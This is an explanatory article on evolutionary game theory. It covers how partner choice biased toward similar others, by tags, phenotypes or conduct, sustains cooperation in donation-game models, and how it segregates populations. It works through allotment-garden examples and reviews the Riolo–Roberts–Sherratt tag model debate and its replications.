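# Cooperating only with similar others: how biased partner choice sustains cooperation and segregates populations

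## What is biased partner choice, and what problem does it address?

Biased partner choice is the tendency of individuals to deal with some partners rather than others, and especially to favour those who resemble them. It is a topic in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals who do well leave more offspring or more imitators. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) applies this theory to cells, viruses and animals, as well as to ideas and habits among people. Researchers study biased partner choice because it offers one explanation of how helping can survive when it puts the helper at a disadvantage and anyone may accept help without returning it. They also study its side effect, which is that individuals who deal only with their own kind can end up in separate groups that cooperate internally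 and have little to do with one another.

### The donation game

Imagine an allotment site where gardeners go away in summer and need somebody to water their plots. Watering a neighbour's plot costs an hour. It saves the neighbour a crop that would take three hours of work to replace. This is a donation game: helping costs the helper an amount c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b. A cooperator helps. A cheater accepts help and never gives it (many papers write "defector" or "egoist"). If two gardeners each have one chance to help the other, and b = 3 and c = 1, the first gardener's payoffs are these:

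| | The other helps | The other does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **First gardener helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **First gardener does not help** | 3 | 0 |

Each gardener gains an hour by staying at home, whatever the other does. They get 3 instead of 2 if the other helps, and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. But if both stay at home they get 0 each, while if both helped they would get 2 each. The donation game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when each player chooses whether to help the other. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes it as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves.

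Suppose 100 gardeners draw their partners by lot. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the general formula: in a population of N individuals who meet at random, a cheater's expected payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1). The first term is the cost that the cheater saves. The second arises because a cooperator cannot be her own partner and so has one fewer cooperator to meet, an effect that shrinks as the population grows. The gap does not depend on the number of cooperators, so among the 100 gardeners it is always 1.03, even though everyone earns less when cooperators are scarce. With 90 cooperators, cheaters average 2.73 and cooperators 1.70. With ten, cheaters average 0.30 and cooperators lose 0.73.

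If gardeners copy whoever is doing better, cooperators gradually disappear and the whole site earns nothing. Rand and Nowak (2013), in *Human Cooperation*, conclude more generally that cooperation needs some "interaction structure", a pattern in who meets whom or who competes with whom, that lets helping do better than cheating.

The cheaters' success depends on the lottery. If cooperators met only cooperators, they would earn 2 each, and the cheaters, left with one another, would earn 0. Even partial sorting can give cooperators the advantage, provided they meet other cooperators sufficiently more often than cheaters do. How much more often depends on the cost and benefit of cooperating. A gardener cannot see who the other cooperators are, but one remedy is to deal only with people who resemble her. Offspring inherit both looks and behaviour from their parents, and imitators often copy how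 someone dresses along with how they act. Where that happens, people who look alike also tend to act alike, so a cooperator who favours similar partners will meet other cooperators more often than she would by chance.

### Whom to meet and whom to help

A gardener can base two decisions on how similar someone is to her. She can choose whose plot to rent next to, and she can choose whether to water her neighbour's plot. Researchers often group these decisions under headings such as "similarity-based cooperation", although they work differently.

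*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) presents the first of two contrasting models. Its agents meet at random and are selective only about whom they help. Each agent has a tag, an observable marker that need not reveal how the agent behaves, and a tolerance, the largest difference in tags at which it will still help. Tags in this model are numbers between 0 and 1. Agent A helps agent B if |t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A, where t is the tag and T is the tolerance. For example, an agent with tag 0.40 and tolerance 0.05 helps anyone whose tag is between 0.35 and 0.45. Helping need not be mutual. A partner with tag 0.44 and tolerance 0.01 receives this agent's help but does not help in return.

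In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) do the opposite by biasing who meets whom. In the main version of their model, individuals interact only with those who carry the same trait, and their strategy for cooperating does not depend on the partner's trait. This bias towards similar partners is homophily in the strict sense; a bias towards different partners is heterophily.

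Suppose that half of the gardeners wear green hats and half wear blue, and that all of them are discriminators, individuals who help only those with the same or a similar tag. If they meet at random, about half of the meetings pair gardeners with the same colour hat and yield 2 to each, while the rest yield nothing, so the average payoff is about 1. If they meet only their own colour, the average is 2. In a donation game, the average payoff as a share of the maximum, b − c, equals the rate of cooperation. The site with biased meeting therefore has 100 per cent cooperation and the site with biased helping about 50 per cent, though at neither site do gardeners help anyone wearing the other colour. A high rate of cooperation can coexist with complete separation, which is a reason to check whether a model biases meeting or helping before comparing its results with another model's.

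In *ネットワーク型囚人のジレンマ* (roughly, "The network prisoner's dilemma"), Hayashi, Jin and Yamagishi (1993) gave each of 28 simulated players one of four rules for choosing partners and one of seven rules for cooperating with them. Five of the cooperation rules were variants of tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the partner did last. The partner-choice rule affected a player's total score more than the cooperation rule did, and which cooperation rule worked well depended on the partner-choice rule it was paired with. Both results varied with the game's payoffs, so they may not hold in every game, but they suggest that studies with assigned partners leave out an important influence on how well players do.

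Researchers who study animal and human behaviour make a similar distinction. *To Punish or to Leave* (2015) contrasts partner choice, which is control over whom one meets or keeps as a partner, with partner control, which is the use of reward and punishment on a current partner. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points out that many laboratory games force people to play with whomever they get, whereas people outside the laboratory can usually leave. The two categories overlap a little, because deserting a partner affects them in much the same way as ceasing to cooperate with them, as *Biological trade and markets* (2016) observes.

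### Conduct, tags and like minds

Similarity is only one basis for choosing a partner, and it can mean a shared marker or shared behavior. The allotment example can illustrate all of this.

A gardener may choose partners by their past conduct, working with those who watered last summer. The title of Hayashi (1993), *From TIT-for-TAT to OUT-for-TAT*, refers to how this changes the classic strategy, with the injured player leaving instead of retaliating. Choice by conduct is not strictly a preference for similar partners, since cheaters also prefer partners who water. Cooperators end up together because they stay with one another and leave cheaters. The population need not become uniformly cooperative. Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal*, let simulated players choose and refuse partners over repeated games. Besides the usual populations of friendly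 cooperators, they found long-lived mixtures of different strategies, each with its own social network.

The method is limited because the gardener must remember what her neighbours did or hear about it from others, and she learns only about conduct that somebody saw. In a model from *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025), individuals whose partners are easy to replace help more where others can observe them, but they have less of a stake in their current partner and help less when nobody is looking. A neighbour in serious trouble may then find that his friends have left him for other partners.

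She may instead go by a tag, watering only for people who wear a green hat or have the accent of her own village. Riolo and colleagues include hats and accents among their examples of tags. She needs no memory or gossip to use a tag, only the ability to see or hear a difference. But a cheater can fake some tags, for example by buying a green hat.

She may instead look for like-minded gardeners, who follow the same rule as she does, such as "water whenever someone asks". If she could read that rule directly, the cheater with the green hat would get nothing from her, because only people who water would match her. Cheaters who sought out their own kind would find each other and earn 0. A shared strategy is therefore the safest of the three bases for choosing a partner, but it is also the hardest to use, because rules of conduct are not visible. She has to infer them from what people did, or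 from how they talk and present themselves, and a cheater can learn to talk like someone who waters. So a preference for the like-minded tends to become choice by conduct or choice by tag, with the same weaknesses.

The idea has roots in biology, complex systems theory and sociology. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained help among relatives by showing that selection favours it when rb − c > 0, with r the genetic relatedness of helper and recipient. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (2026) recounts his further point that kinship is not strictly necessary if a gene for helping also gives its bearers a conspicuous label. Richard Dawkins named the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), using a green beard as the label. *Selfish genetic elements* (2018) says such a gene must produce the label, let carriers recognise it in others, and make them help those who bear it. Biologists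 long thought this fanciful, but then found cases in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants. Because the green beard is a tag tied to the behaviour itself, it is the pure case of choosing by shared strategy. The tags that the computer scientist John Holland described in the 1990s start out arbitrary, with no such tie to behaviour. They matter because they let agents interact selectively and so form groups with boundaries. Sociologists had been describing the pattern in human friendships since Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton wrote about homophily in 1954. Lazarsfeld and Merton separated likeness of status, such as age, ethnicity or occupation, from likeness of values and beliefs, which comes close to the difference between a tag and a shared outlook. Later sociologists cautioned that a group that makes up 80 per cent of a town will have mostly internal friendships even if its members choose blindly,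 so only the excess over that baseline counts as a preference.

### Who can meet whom

So far any gardener could meet any other, but in a structured population individuals meet only their neighbours or network contacts. The simplest structure is a lattice, a grid like a chessboard, on which each individual interacts with the four adjacent squares (the von Neumann neighbourhood) or all eight surrounding ones (the Moore neighbourhood). An allotment site with fixed plots is a lattice. Individuals on a lattice can still have some choice of partner. In *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (2025), some agents are "roaming" and may redraw the set of neighbours they interact with after each round.

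In a changing network, ties form and break over time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of Interactions and Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, let players form new ties during the game. Cooperation had the best chance when players sought out more successful individuals and when each player could attract only a limited number of new ties.

A model can include spatial structure, tags, or both. Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, note that tag-based cooperation can evolve without spatial structure, though space can strengthen it. Their model has the usual four strategies: universal cooperators help everyone, cheaters help no one, discriminators help only agents with their own tag, and a fourth type helps only agents with a different tag. Tags alone can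 also create a kind of structure. If agents help only those whose tags fall within their tolerance, each agent has in effect a neighbourhood of similar agents, even if they all move freely.

### Cohesion without integration

Such neighbourhoods protect the cooperators, but they may also divide the population. Cohesion means cooperation within groups, while integration means contact and cooperation between them. A population is segregated when its groups have fewer contacts with each other than random mixing would produce.

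When green-hatted and blue-hatted gardeners on an allotment help only those with their own hat colour, cohesion is perfect but there is no integration. No gardener has a reason to change this alone. A green-hatted gardener who starts watering for blue hats spends an hour each time and gets nothing back, because the blue hats still help only each other.

In the model of Chen and colleagues, the division helps cooperation. They derive how large b/c must be for selection to favour cooperation, given the number of different traits in the population. If, on average, one individual per generation draws a new strategy at random and one draws a new trait, the benefit must be more than 11 times the cost with two traits, 4.3 times with ten, and 3.5 times with a very large number. Cutting the population into more and smaller compartments therefore makes cooperation easier, but individuals in this model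 never meet anyone from another compartment. The formula holds for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces.

Groups can stay segregated even after cooperation at their borders is restored. Traulsen and Claussen (2004), in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, placed similarity-based cooperators on a grid and found that a simple forecasting rule removed the zones of poor cooperation where groups touched, but the groups stayed apart. An experiment in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2023) suggests a similar pattern among people. Participants who could choose their partners sorted themselves by type and cooperated more than participants with assigned partners. Under free choice, cooperation rose over time in the five groups recruited online but fell in the sixteen recruited through a university.

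Cooperation may be possible without segregation. In *Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation* (2015), agents with tags could move, and their tolerance for neighbours with different tags evolved along with their behaviour. Some populations segregated, much as in Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, where quite mild preferences about neighbours are enough to segregate a town. For other values of the benefit b, the population stayed mixed and the agents came to prefer this, moving on average only when more than 85 per cent of their neighbours shared their tag.

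## When does favouring similar partners make cooperation pay?

Cooperators on the allotment lose to cheaters when everyone draws partners by lot, and win when each kind meets only itself. At some degree of sorting between these extremes, the two do equally well, and this break-even point is easy to calculate in the donation game. It is harder to explain how a mere tag could sort people well enough to reach that point, and keep doing so.

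### The assortment condition

Suppose that a share x of a large population cooperates. Each individual meets a partner of its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets someone at random. A random partner is a cooperator with probability x, so the chances of meeting a cooperator are:

- for a cooperator, r + (1 − r)x
- for a cheater, (1 − r)x

A cooperator always loses c and gains b if her partner cooperates, so her expected payoff is b[r + (1 − r)x] − c. A cheater loses nothing and expects b(1 − r)x. Subtracting the second payoff from the first cancels the terms containing x and leaves rb − c. Cooperators do better exactly when rb > c, that is, when r > c/b.

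With the gardeners' numbers, b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third for cooperators to do better than cheaters. If r is 0.5 and only 10 per cent of gardeners cooperate, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.55, so she earns 0.65 on average, while a cheater earns 0.15. If 90 per cent cooperate, a cooperator earns 1.85 and a cheater 1.35, so the gap is still 0.5. If r is only 0.2, cheaters earn 0.4 more than cooperators, however many gardeners cooperate.

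Because the gap does not depend on x, cooperators spread from any starting share if r is high enough and die out if it is not. This is specific to the donation game, in which the helper loses the same amount and the partner gains the same amount whoever the partner is. *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* (Nax and Rigos, 2015) analysed a wider class of games. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 0.5 each, two cheaters get 0, and a cheater who meets a cooperator gets 1 and leaves her with −0.8. By the paper's formula, an all-cooperator population and an all-cheater population are both stable when r lies between 0.5 and about 0.62. Cooperation can then persist once it is common, but it cannot spread from a handful of cooperators.

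### Hamilton's rule and Bergstrom's index

The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for help among relatives. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* explains that r in Hamilton's rule is the probability that helper and recipient carry copies of a gene that come from a common ancestor. If organisms inherit each gene from one parent or the other at random, two full siblings get the gene from the same parent half of the time. Otherwise they get it from different parents and, if the parents are unrelated, match no more often than strangers do. This is the matching process above with r = 0.5, so helping a sibling is advantageous when b > 2c.

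The economist Ted Bergstrom generalised this connection in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2001). He defined an index of assortativity as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a cheater's chance of meeting one, and calculated it for relatives under both genetic and cultural inheritance. The index equals r in the process above, but it can be calculated for any pattern of meetings. Cooperators still do better when the index times b exceeds c, because their payoffs differ from cheaters' only in the cost of cooperating and the chance of meeting a cooperator. This condition is the same whether the sorting comes from family ties, living close together or choosing partners.

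It matters whether r stays constant as the population changes. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) distinguishes structural assortment, which arises when different types have different surroundings, from selective assortment, in which individuals pick partners. In its selective model, each individual looks at k candidates, recognises their strategies, and chooses one of its own type if there is one. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator is paired with a cheater only when all k candidates are cheaters, which has probability (1 − x)^k. A cheater is paired with a cooperator only when all k are cooperators, which has probability x^k. The index r is therefore 1 − (1 − x)^k − x^k.

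With two candidates, it is 0.5 when the types are equally common but 0.18 when only 10 per cent cooperate. For b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators gain ground only while they make up between 21 and 79 per cent of the population. With ten candidates, the range widens to between 4 and 96 per cent. Cooperators therefore cannot spread this way when they are rare, because they seldom find each other. Rare cheaters also seldom find each other, but they always survive because they end up with cooperators as partners. The model favours cooperators by assuming that cheaters look for other cheaters, which real cheaters would have no reason to do.

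People may also disagree about how much sorting they want. In Nax and Rigos's model, players in effect vote on whether similar players should be matched more or less often. Each player's vote depends on how their last match turned out. In most of the games they studied, the population settled on either complete sorting or no sorting.

### Why a shared tag is not enough

In these calculations r refers to behaviour, not to tags such as hats. If a group of gardeners all wear green hats, a cheater among them still earns c more than a cooperator, or slightly more than c if the group is small, just as in a group without hats. This is true however generous the group is. Tags can favour cooperation only when some tags have a larger share of cooperators than others.

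Suppose half of the gardeners wear green and half wear blue, and they meet only others in the same colour. In the green group 90 per cent cooperate, and in the blue group 10 per cent do. Nine in ten cooperators are therefore green, and nine in ten cheaters are blue. The chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a cheater it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The index is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so cooperation gains if 0.64b > c, or when b is more than about 1.56 times c.

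With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are these:

| | Green group | Blue group | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1.70 | −0.70 | 1.46 |
| **Cheater** | 2.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Cheaters are ahead of cooperators by 1 in each group but behind by 0.92 overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because most cooperators are in the group where everybody does well.

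The size of the advantage depends on how much the groups differ. If cooperators made up 60 and 40 per cent of the two groups instead of 90 and 10, the index would be only 0.04 and b would have to be 25 times c. In general, when everyone meets only their own group, the index is the variance in the share of cooperators across groups divided by x(1 − x), where x is the share in the whole population. Bergstrom (2012), in *Models of Assortative Matching*, notes that his index corresponds closely to Sewall Wright's F-statistic, a standard measure of inbreeding in genetics.

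This advantage does not last. The next table shows how the allotment site changes over time when each kind of gardener multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff. Each gardener keeps the same hat and habits throughout, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Cooperators among green | Cooperators among blue | Green share of site | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
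| 1 | 77% | 4% | 83% | 64% |
| 2 | 55% | 1% | 94% | 52% |
| 3 | 31% | 1% | 98% | 30% |
| 5 | 6% | 0% | 99% | 6% |

At first the green group grows so fast that cooperators become more common overall, even though their share is falling within both groups. Their overall share peaks at about 64 per cent, when the index has fallen to one third, the break-even value for these payoffs. By then most of the site is green, and too few blue members remain for the green group's faster growth to offset the decline of cooperators within each group. Cheaters then take over the green group, leaving almost the whole site green and uncooperative.

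Even the early rise depends on the green group being able to expand. If each colour always got half of the plots, individuals would compete only with others of their own colour, and cheaters would gain from the start. The assortment condition assumes that everyone competes with everyone else for room in the next generation.

Cooperation lasts only if something keeps creating groups with different shares of cooperators, and new tags can do this. If a cooperator is the first to wear a red hat, and her descendants inherit both the hat and the habit of cooperating, the red group starts with no cheaters. If a cheater founds a group, its members get no help from one another. The red group will eventually acquire cheaters, either because a member stops cooperating or because a cheater from another group starts wearing a red hat, so new tags have to appear often enough for cooperators to found new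 groups.

### Similarity as evidence of shared ancestry

Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, built this renewal into an exactly solvable model. Each of N individuals has a strategy and a phenotype, here a visible trait that serves as a tag. Phenotypes are whole numbers on an endless line. An offspring has its parent's phenotype with probability 1 − 2v, and moves one step up or one step down with probability v each. It inherits its parent's strategy with probability 1 − u and otherwise gets one of the two strategies at random. Strategy and phenotype mutate independently.

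Each individual is either a cheater or a discriminator, who helps only those with exactly her own phenotype. Everyone interacts with everyone, so there is no spatial structure. In each generation, N offspring replace the whole population, and an individual's chance of being the parent of each offspring rises slightly with her payoff.

The population's phenotypes form a cluster that drifts along the line and has a standard deviation of √(2Nv), which is about seven steps for 100 individuals with v = 0.25. The cluster sometimes splits, but usually only one piece survives.

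Phenotype does not influence strategy in this model, but the two are correlated. Family lines drift apart in phenotype over time, so two individuals with the same phenotype probably have a recent common ancestor. Their lines have then had little time to change strategy either. A discriminator who helps others of her own phenotype is therefore more likely than chance to be helping another discriminator.

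Antal and colleagues measure this with three probabilities, for individuals picked at random:

- z: two individuals have the same phenotype
- g: two individuals have the same phenotype and the same strategy
- h: two individuals have the same phenotype, and a third has the same strategy as one of them

In a large population, selection favours discriminators when bg − cz > (b − c)h. The left side reflects what discriminators gain from each other's help minus what they spend on helping. The right side corrects for the average payoff in the population, against which everybody competes. Rearranging gives a threshold for the benefit-to-cost ratio:

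b/c > (z − h)/(g − h)

This is the assortment condition again. Let G = g/z, the chance that two individuals who share a phenotype also share a strategy, and let H = h/z, the chance that the third individual matches. Then the condition becomes Rb > c, with R = (G − H)/(1 − H). Biologists use a formula of this form for genetic relatedness, but with a plain population average in place of H. Here H gives more weight to individuals who share their phenotype with many others.

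The threshold is lowest when phenotypes change often and strategies rarely. In a large population, the benefit must then exceed 1 + 2/√3 (about 2.15) times the cost, which corresponds to an R of about 0.46. This threshold applies even without spatial structure. Antal and colleagues point out that earlier work on tags in well-mixed populations had found cooperation difficult to obtain.

Slow phenotype mutation makes cooperation much harder. When strategy mutation is very rare, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 77 if there is one phenotype change in the whole population every hundred generations. The threshold falls to 9.6 with one change every ten generations, 2.9 with one per generation, and 2.2 with ten per generation. If phenotypes hardly ever change, nearly everyone has the same one, so a shared phenotype provides little information about a partner.

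Strategy mutation raises the threshold, because it keeps putting new cheaters into groups of discriminators. With frequent phenotype changes, the threshold is 2.57 if one offspring picks a new strategy at random every two generations, and about 11 if fifty do so in every generation. Antal and colleagues think the combination of frequent phenotype changes and rare strategy changes is realistic in some settings. Many genes might shape appearance while only a few govern strategy, and people may find it easier to change their appearance than their basic behaviour.

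These thresholds, too, hold for weak selection. This assumption makes the problem solvable because the three probabilities can then be calculated for a population in which nobody has an advantage and only chance decides whose family line continues. It also means that selection "favours" discriminators above the threshold only in the sense that they make up more than half of the population on average over a very long time. Their average share may be only slightly more than half, and when strategy mutation is rare, the population spends long periods with almost no discriminators.

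The threshold also doesn't measure how much help people give. The conditions that are best for discriminators leave each of them willing to help only a tiny part of the population. In a large population, the probability z that two individuals share a phenotype is about 1/√(8Nv). With 10,000 individuals and v = 0.25, this is about 0.7 per cent, so a discriminator helps roughly 70 others and refuses the rest.

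### Imperfect recognition

Few animals or people treat similarity as all-or-nothing. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, Kroumi (2026) replaced exact matching with a gradual rule. A discriminator helps someone at phenotypic distance d with probability e^(−αd), where α is the discrimination parameter, so she always helps those who share her phenotype. If α is 0.5, she helps someone one step away with probability 0.61 and someone five steps away with probability 0.08. As α approaches zero, she helps everybody, and as it becomes very large, she helps only those who match her exactly.

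A phenotype can have several independent traits, or dimensions, and d is the total number of steps by which two individuals differ across all of them. The following thresholds come from Kroumi's formulas for a large population in which, on average, one offspring per generation picks a strategy at random and three change phenotype.

| α | Chance of helping one step away | Threshold b/c, one trait | Threshold b/c, very many traits |
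|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 33.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Exact matching | 0 | 3.5 | 1.55 |

Kroumi proves that the threshold always falls as α rises, even though sharper discrimination means less help. A helper loses c whoever receives the help, but the benefit to the helper's own strategy depends on the recipient. Individuals with very different phenotypes are likely to be distant relations, so help given to them reaches cheaters nearly as often as help given at random. Withholding it avoids the loss of c where help is least useful and raises the average chance that a recipient is another discriminator.

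At the other extreme, indiscriminate help never meets the condition in these models. As α approaches zero, help reaches discriminators and cheaters in proportion to their numbers, so members of both types receive the same amount, but only discriminators give it. The assortment r then falls to zero. No finite benefit b can make 0 × b exceed c, so the threshold goes to infinity.

Additional traits lower the threshold for a related reason. With one trait, two family lines that have drifted apart can easily drift back together, so some matches are coincidences. Such matches are less likely with many traits, because the lines would have to coincide on every one. When phenotypes change very often, two traits are enough to lower the threshold to 1, so cooperation is favoured whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, whereas with one trait the threshold never falls below 2.15. A gardener who judges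 similarity by hat, accent and taste in vegetables is less likely to be misled by a coincidence than one who looks only at hats, provided that the three traits vary independently.

### When phenotypes run out

Real cues are more limited than an endless line of phenotypes, which always has room for new ones. Social insects, for example, tell nestmates from strangers by blends of chemicals on the body surface, but can distinguish only a limited number of blends. Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, therefore gave each trait a fixed number of values, L, arranged in a circle. Some traits are naturally circular, such as the time of day at which an animal is active. With five values, the last is followed by the first, and no two are more than two steps apart. The rule for helping is still e^(−αd), where d is the number of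 steps the shorter way round.

Sharper discrimination and additional traits again lower the threshold, and strategy mutation raises it. On the endless line, more phenotype mutation helped discriminators or at worst did no harm. But on the circle, the threshold goes to infinity when phenotypes change very slowly or very fast, so cooperation is easiest at rates in between.

Two traits with five values each, and exact matching, can serve as an example. Suppose that one in every N births brings a random strategy. Kroumi's formula then gives these thresholds:

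| Phenotype changes per N births | Threshold b/c |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 7.8 |

Slow change fails for the same reason as on the line, because a shared phenotype can be very old. Fast change also fails, because there are only 25 phenotypes and family lines pass through all of them repeatedly, so two individuals may match by accident even if their last common ancestor lived long ago.

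Blurred recognition raises the threshold here too, from 2.8 under exact matching to 4.6 when α is 1, with two phenotype changes per N births. With a single trait that has only two values, like the green and blue hats, cooperation needs a benefit 10.1 times the cost at the same rates, even when recognition is perfect. That is more than three times the 2.8 that is enough with 25 phenotypes. Two tags seem to be a poor basis for cooperation in such populations, because individuals can easily end up in either group by chance.

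### What the thresholds assume

All of these results assume that help is additive, meaning that each act lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, however much help the recipient has already had. The calculation changes if, for example, a third neighbour's watering adds nothing to a plot that two others have watered. The results also assume that recognising a phenotype doesn't reduce an individual's payoff, and that individuals compete with the whole population for places in the next generation. Competition among neighbours, who may also be kin, makes the analysis more complicated.

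The models of phenotypic similarity include only discriminators and cheaters, with no universal cooperators, and all discriminators in a population have the same α. Kroumi's result therefore compares whole populations: discriminators do better against cheaters in populations where they all discriminate sharply. This does not establish that a sharp discriminator would displace a more tolerant one in the same population.

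The most important assumption is that offspring inherit phenotype and strategy together, and that the two change independently. A cheater's offspring may drift into a generous group, but only by random steps. It cannot identify which group is receiving help and copy that group's phenotype. If it could, cheaters would gather wherever discriminators were most common, and a shared phenotype would no longer be evidence of a shared strategy. As the link between the two weakened, r would shrink towards zero and the benefit needed for cooperation to pay would grow without limit.

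## Can an arbitrary marker sustain cooperation if cheaters can carry it?

Cheaters do better than discriminators within any group that shares a tag. If cheaters can copy tags, cooperation lasts only as long as discriminators switch to new tags faster than cheaters follow them. Researchers have argued since 2001 about whether discriminators can do this when individuals meet at random, and much of the argument is about what cheaters can do in the simulations.

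### Tags and tolerance in a simulated population

The argument began with the model of Riolo and colleagues, in which an agent helps anyone whose tag differs from its own by no more than its tolerance. The population has 100 agents, and the simulation proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, every agent gets a random tag and a random tolerance, both between 0 and 1.
2. In each generation, every agent meets a fixed number of others at random and has one chance to help each of them. These meetings are its pairings.
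3. If the other's tag is within its tolerance, the agent helps. This costs it 0.1 and gives the recipient 1.
4. After all the pairings, each agent compares its total score with that of one other random agent, and the higher scorer of the two leaves an offspring. The best agent leaves two offspring on average, a middling one leaves one, and the worst leaves none.
5. Offspring inherit both tag and tolerance, with occasional mutations. One in ten gets a new random tag. Also one in ten, independently, has its tolerance shifted up or down by a small random amount, typically about 0.01. A tolerance that would fall below zero becomes zero.

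Agents remember nothing and seldom meet the same partner twice, so they cannot repay help or punish a refusal to help. Even so, with three pairings per generation, agents helped in 73.6 per cent of pairings, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. The rate was only 4.3 per cent with two pairings and 79.2 per cent with ten. Riolo and colleagues explain that more pairings give agents with similar tags a better chance of meeting before the next round of reproduction.

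The rate cannot go much higher than 79 per cent, because mutation keeps giving some agents new tags. Even if everyone inherited the same tag except the one in ten who got a new one, both agents would have the common tag in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairings.

With three pairings, the donation rate stays between 73.5 and 73.7 per cent as the cost of helping rises from 0.05 to 0.3, then drops to 60.1 per cent at a cost of 0.4, 24.7 per cent at 0.5 and 2.2 per cent at 0.6. The rate is flat at first because reproduction depends only on which of two agents has the higher score. An agent helps at most three times per generation, so if the cost is below one third, all the help it gives lowers its score by less than one act of help received raises it. The agent that received more help therefore always wins, and the cost matters only when both received the same amount, whether it is 0.05 or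 0.3. So these figures are not good evidence that cooperation can withstand a rising cost.

The reproduction rule also affected how often agents donated when they had only one pairing. The donation rate was 2 per cent under the original rule, but 49 per cent when agents copied a better-scoring agent with a probability that depended on how much better it had done.

### How one tag replaces another

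The donation rate averages 73.6 per cent, but it rises and falls in a cycle. At the start, agents help in about 67 per cent of pairings, because two random tags differ by one third on average and a random tolerance covers that difference two times out of three. Agents with low tolerance then spread, since they receive help from tolerant agents and give little in return. In a typical run, the average tolerance had fallen from 0.5 to 0.02 by generation 70, and the donation rate had fallen to 43 per cent.

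By then, a few small groups happened to have nearly the same tag. Their members helped one another, left more offspring than the rest, and gave rise to a dominant cluster containing 75 to 80 per cent of the population. When a cluster first becomes dominant, an average of 79 per cent of its members have exactly the same tag. Ten generations later, 97 per cent do, because members who help the most common type without being helped in return have died out.

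The members' tolerance then drifts upwards. As long as nobody outside the cluster has a similar tag, a more tolerant member loses almost nothing. Tolerance is also close to zero and can't go below it, so random changes tend to raise the average. Average tolerance rises from about 0.010 when a cluster takes over to 0.027 when the cluster loses its dominance.

Suppose the cluster's tag is 0.40 and its members' tolerance is 0.027. A mutant appears with tag 0.42 and tolerance 0.010. The tags differ by 0.02, so the members help the mutant but the mutant does not help them. It receives as much help as they do and gives almost none, so it beats any member that received the same amount of help. Its offspring inherit its tag, so they help each other while still receiving help from the old cluster. The donation rate drops because help between the two clusters goes only one way. Once the new cluster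 has grown to 75 or 80 per cent of the population, the old one disappears and the donation rate recovers. In the typical run this happened at generations 226 and 356. The new cluster's tolerance then drifts up in turn.

### Compulsory help between identical agents

The mutant cheats the old cluster but has to help its own offspring. Agents can differ in how much tag difference they tolerate, but even an agent with a tolerance of zero must help anyone with exactly its own tag. *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (Roberts and Sherratt, 2002) objected that this rule, not similarity, was sustaining cooperation. With up to 97 per cent of agents sharing one tag, nearly everyone had to help nearly everyone else.

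They reran the simulation with one change, allowing tolerance to fall very slightly below zero. An agent with a negative tolerance helps nobody, although any upward mutation makes it a helper again. The donation rate fell from 73.6 to 1.48 per cent. Agents with the same tag now faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and agents that took help without giving it spread through every cluster.

Riolo and colleagues replicated this result but defended their conclusion in the same exchange. They argued that the modified model produced cheaters unusually often. When an agent's tolerance is 0.01, about one tolerance mutation in six takes it below zero, so a cluster of 100 such agents produces one or two new cheaters every generation. When Riolo and colleagues weakened this bias, similarity could again support cooperation, though how much depended on the number of pairings, the cost of donating and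 the way agents reproduced. They gave no donation rates in the reply.

They also argued that the stability of a single tag group does not determine the rate of cooperation across a population with many changing tags. They agreed that cheaters can invade any particular group, but as that group dies off, another with more reliable cooperators may grow. The average rate of cooperation over time therefore depends on how quickly groups form and how long they last. This argument is the more important of the two because it applies to any model in which new tags can appear. It does not show that groups form quickly enough to sustain cooperation in their own model once agents can cheat.

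### What the replications changed

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the original model twice from its published description. Their two versions agreed with each other, but both gave a donation rate of 42.6 per cent with two pairings, where the published figure was 4.3. They traced the difference to the description's failure to specify which agent reproduces when two have equal scores. The rate is 42.6 per cent if a coin toss decides and 4.4 per cent if the agent making the comparison always wins. The jump in donation between two and three pairings was therefore largely due to how the original program broke ties.

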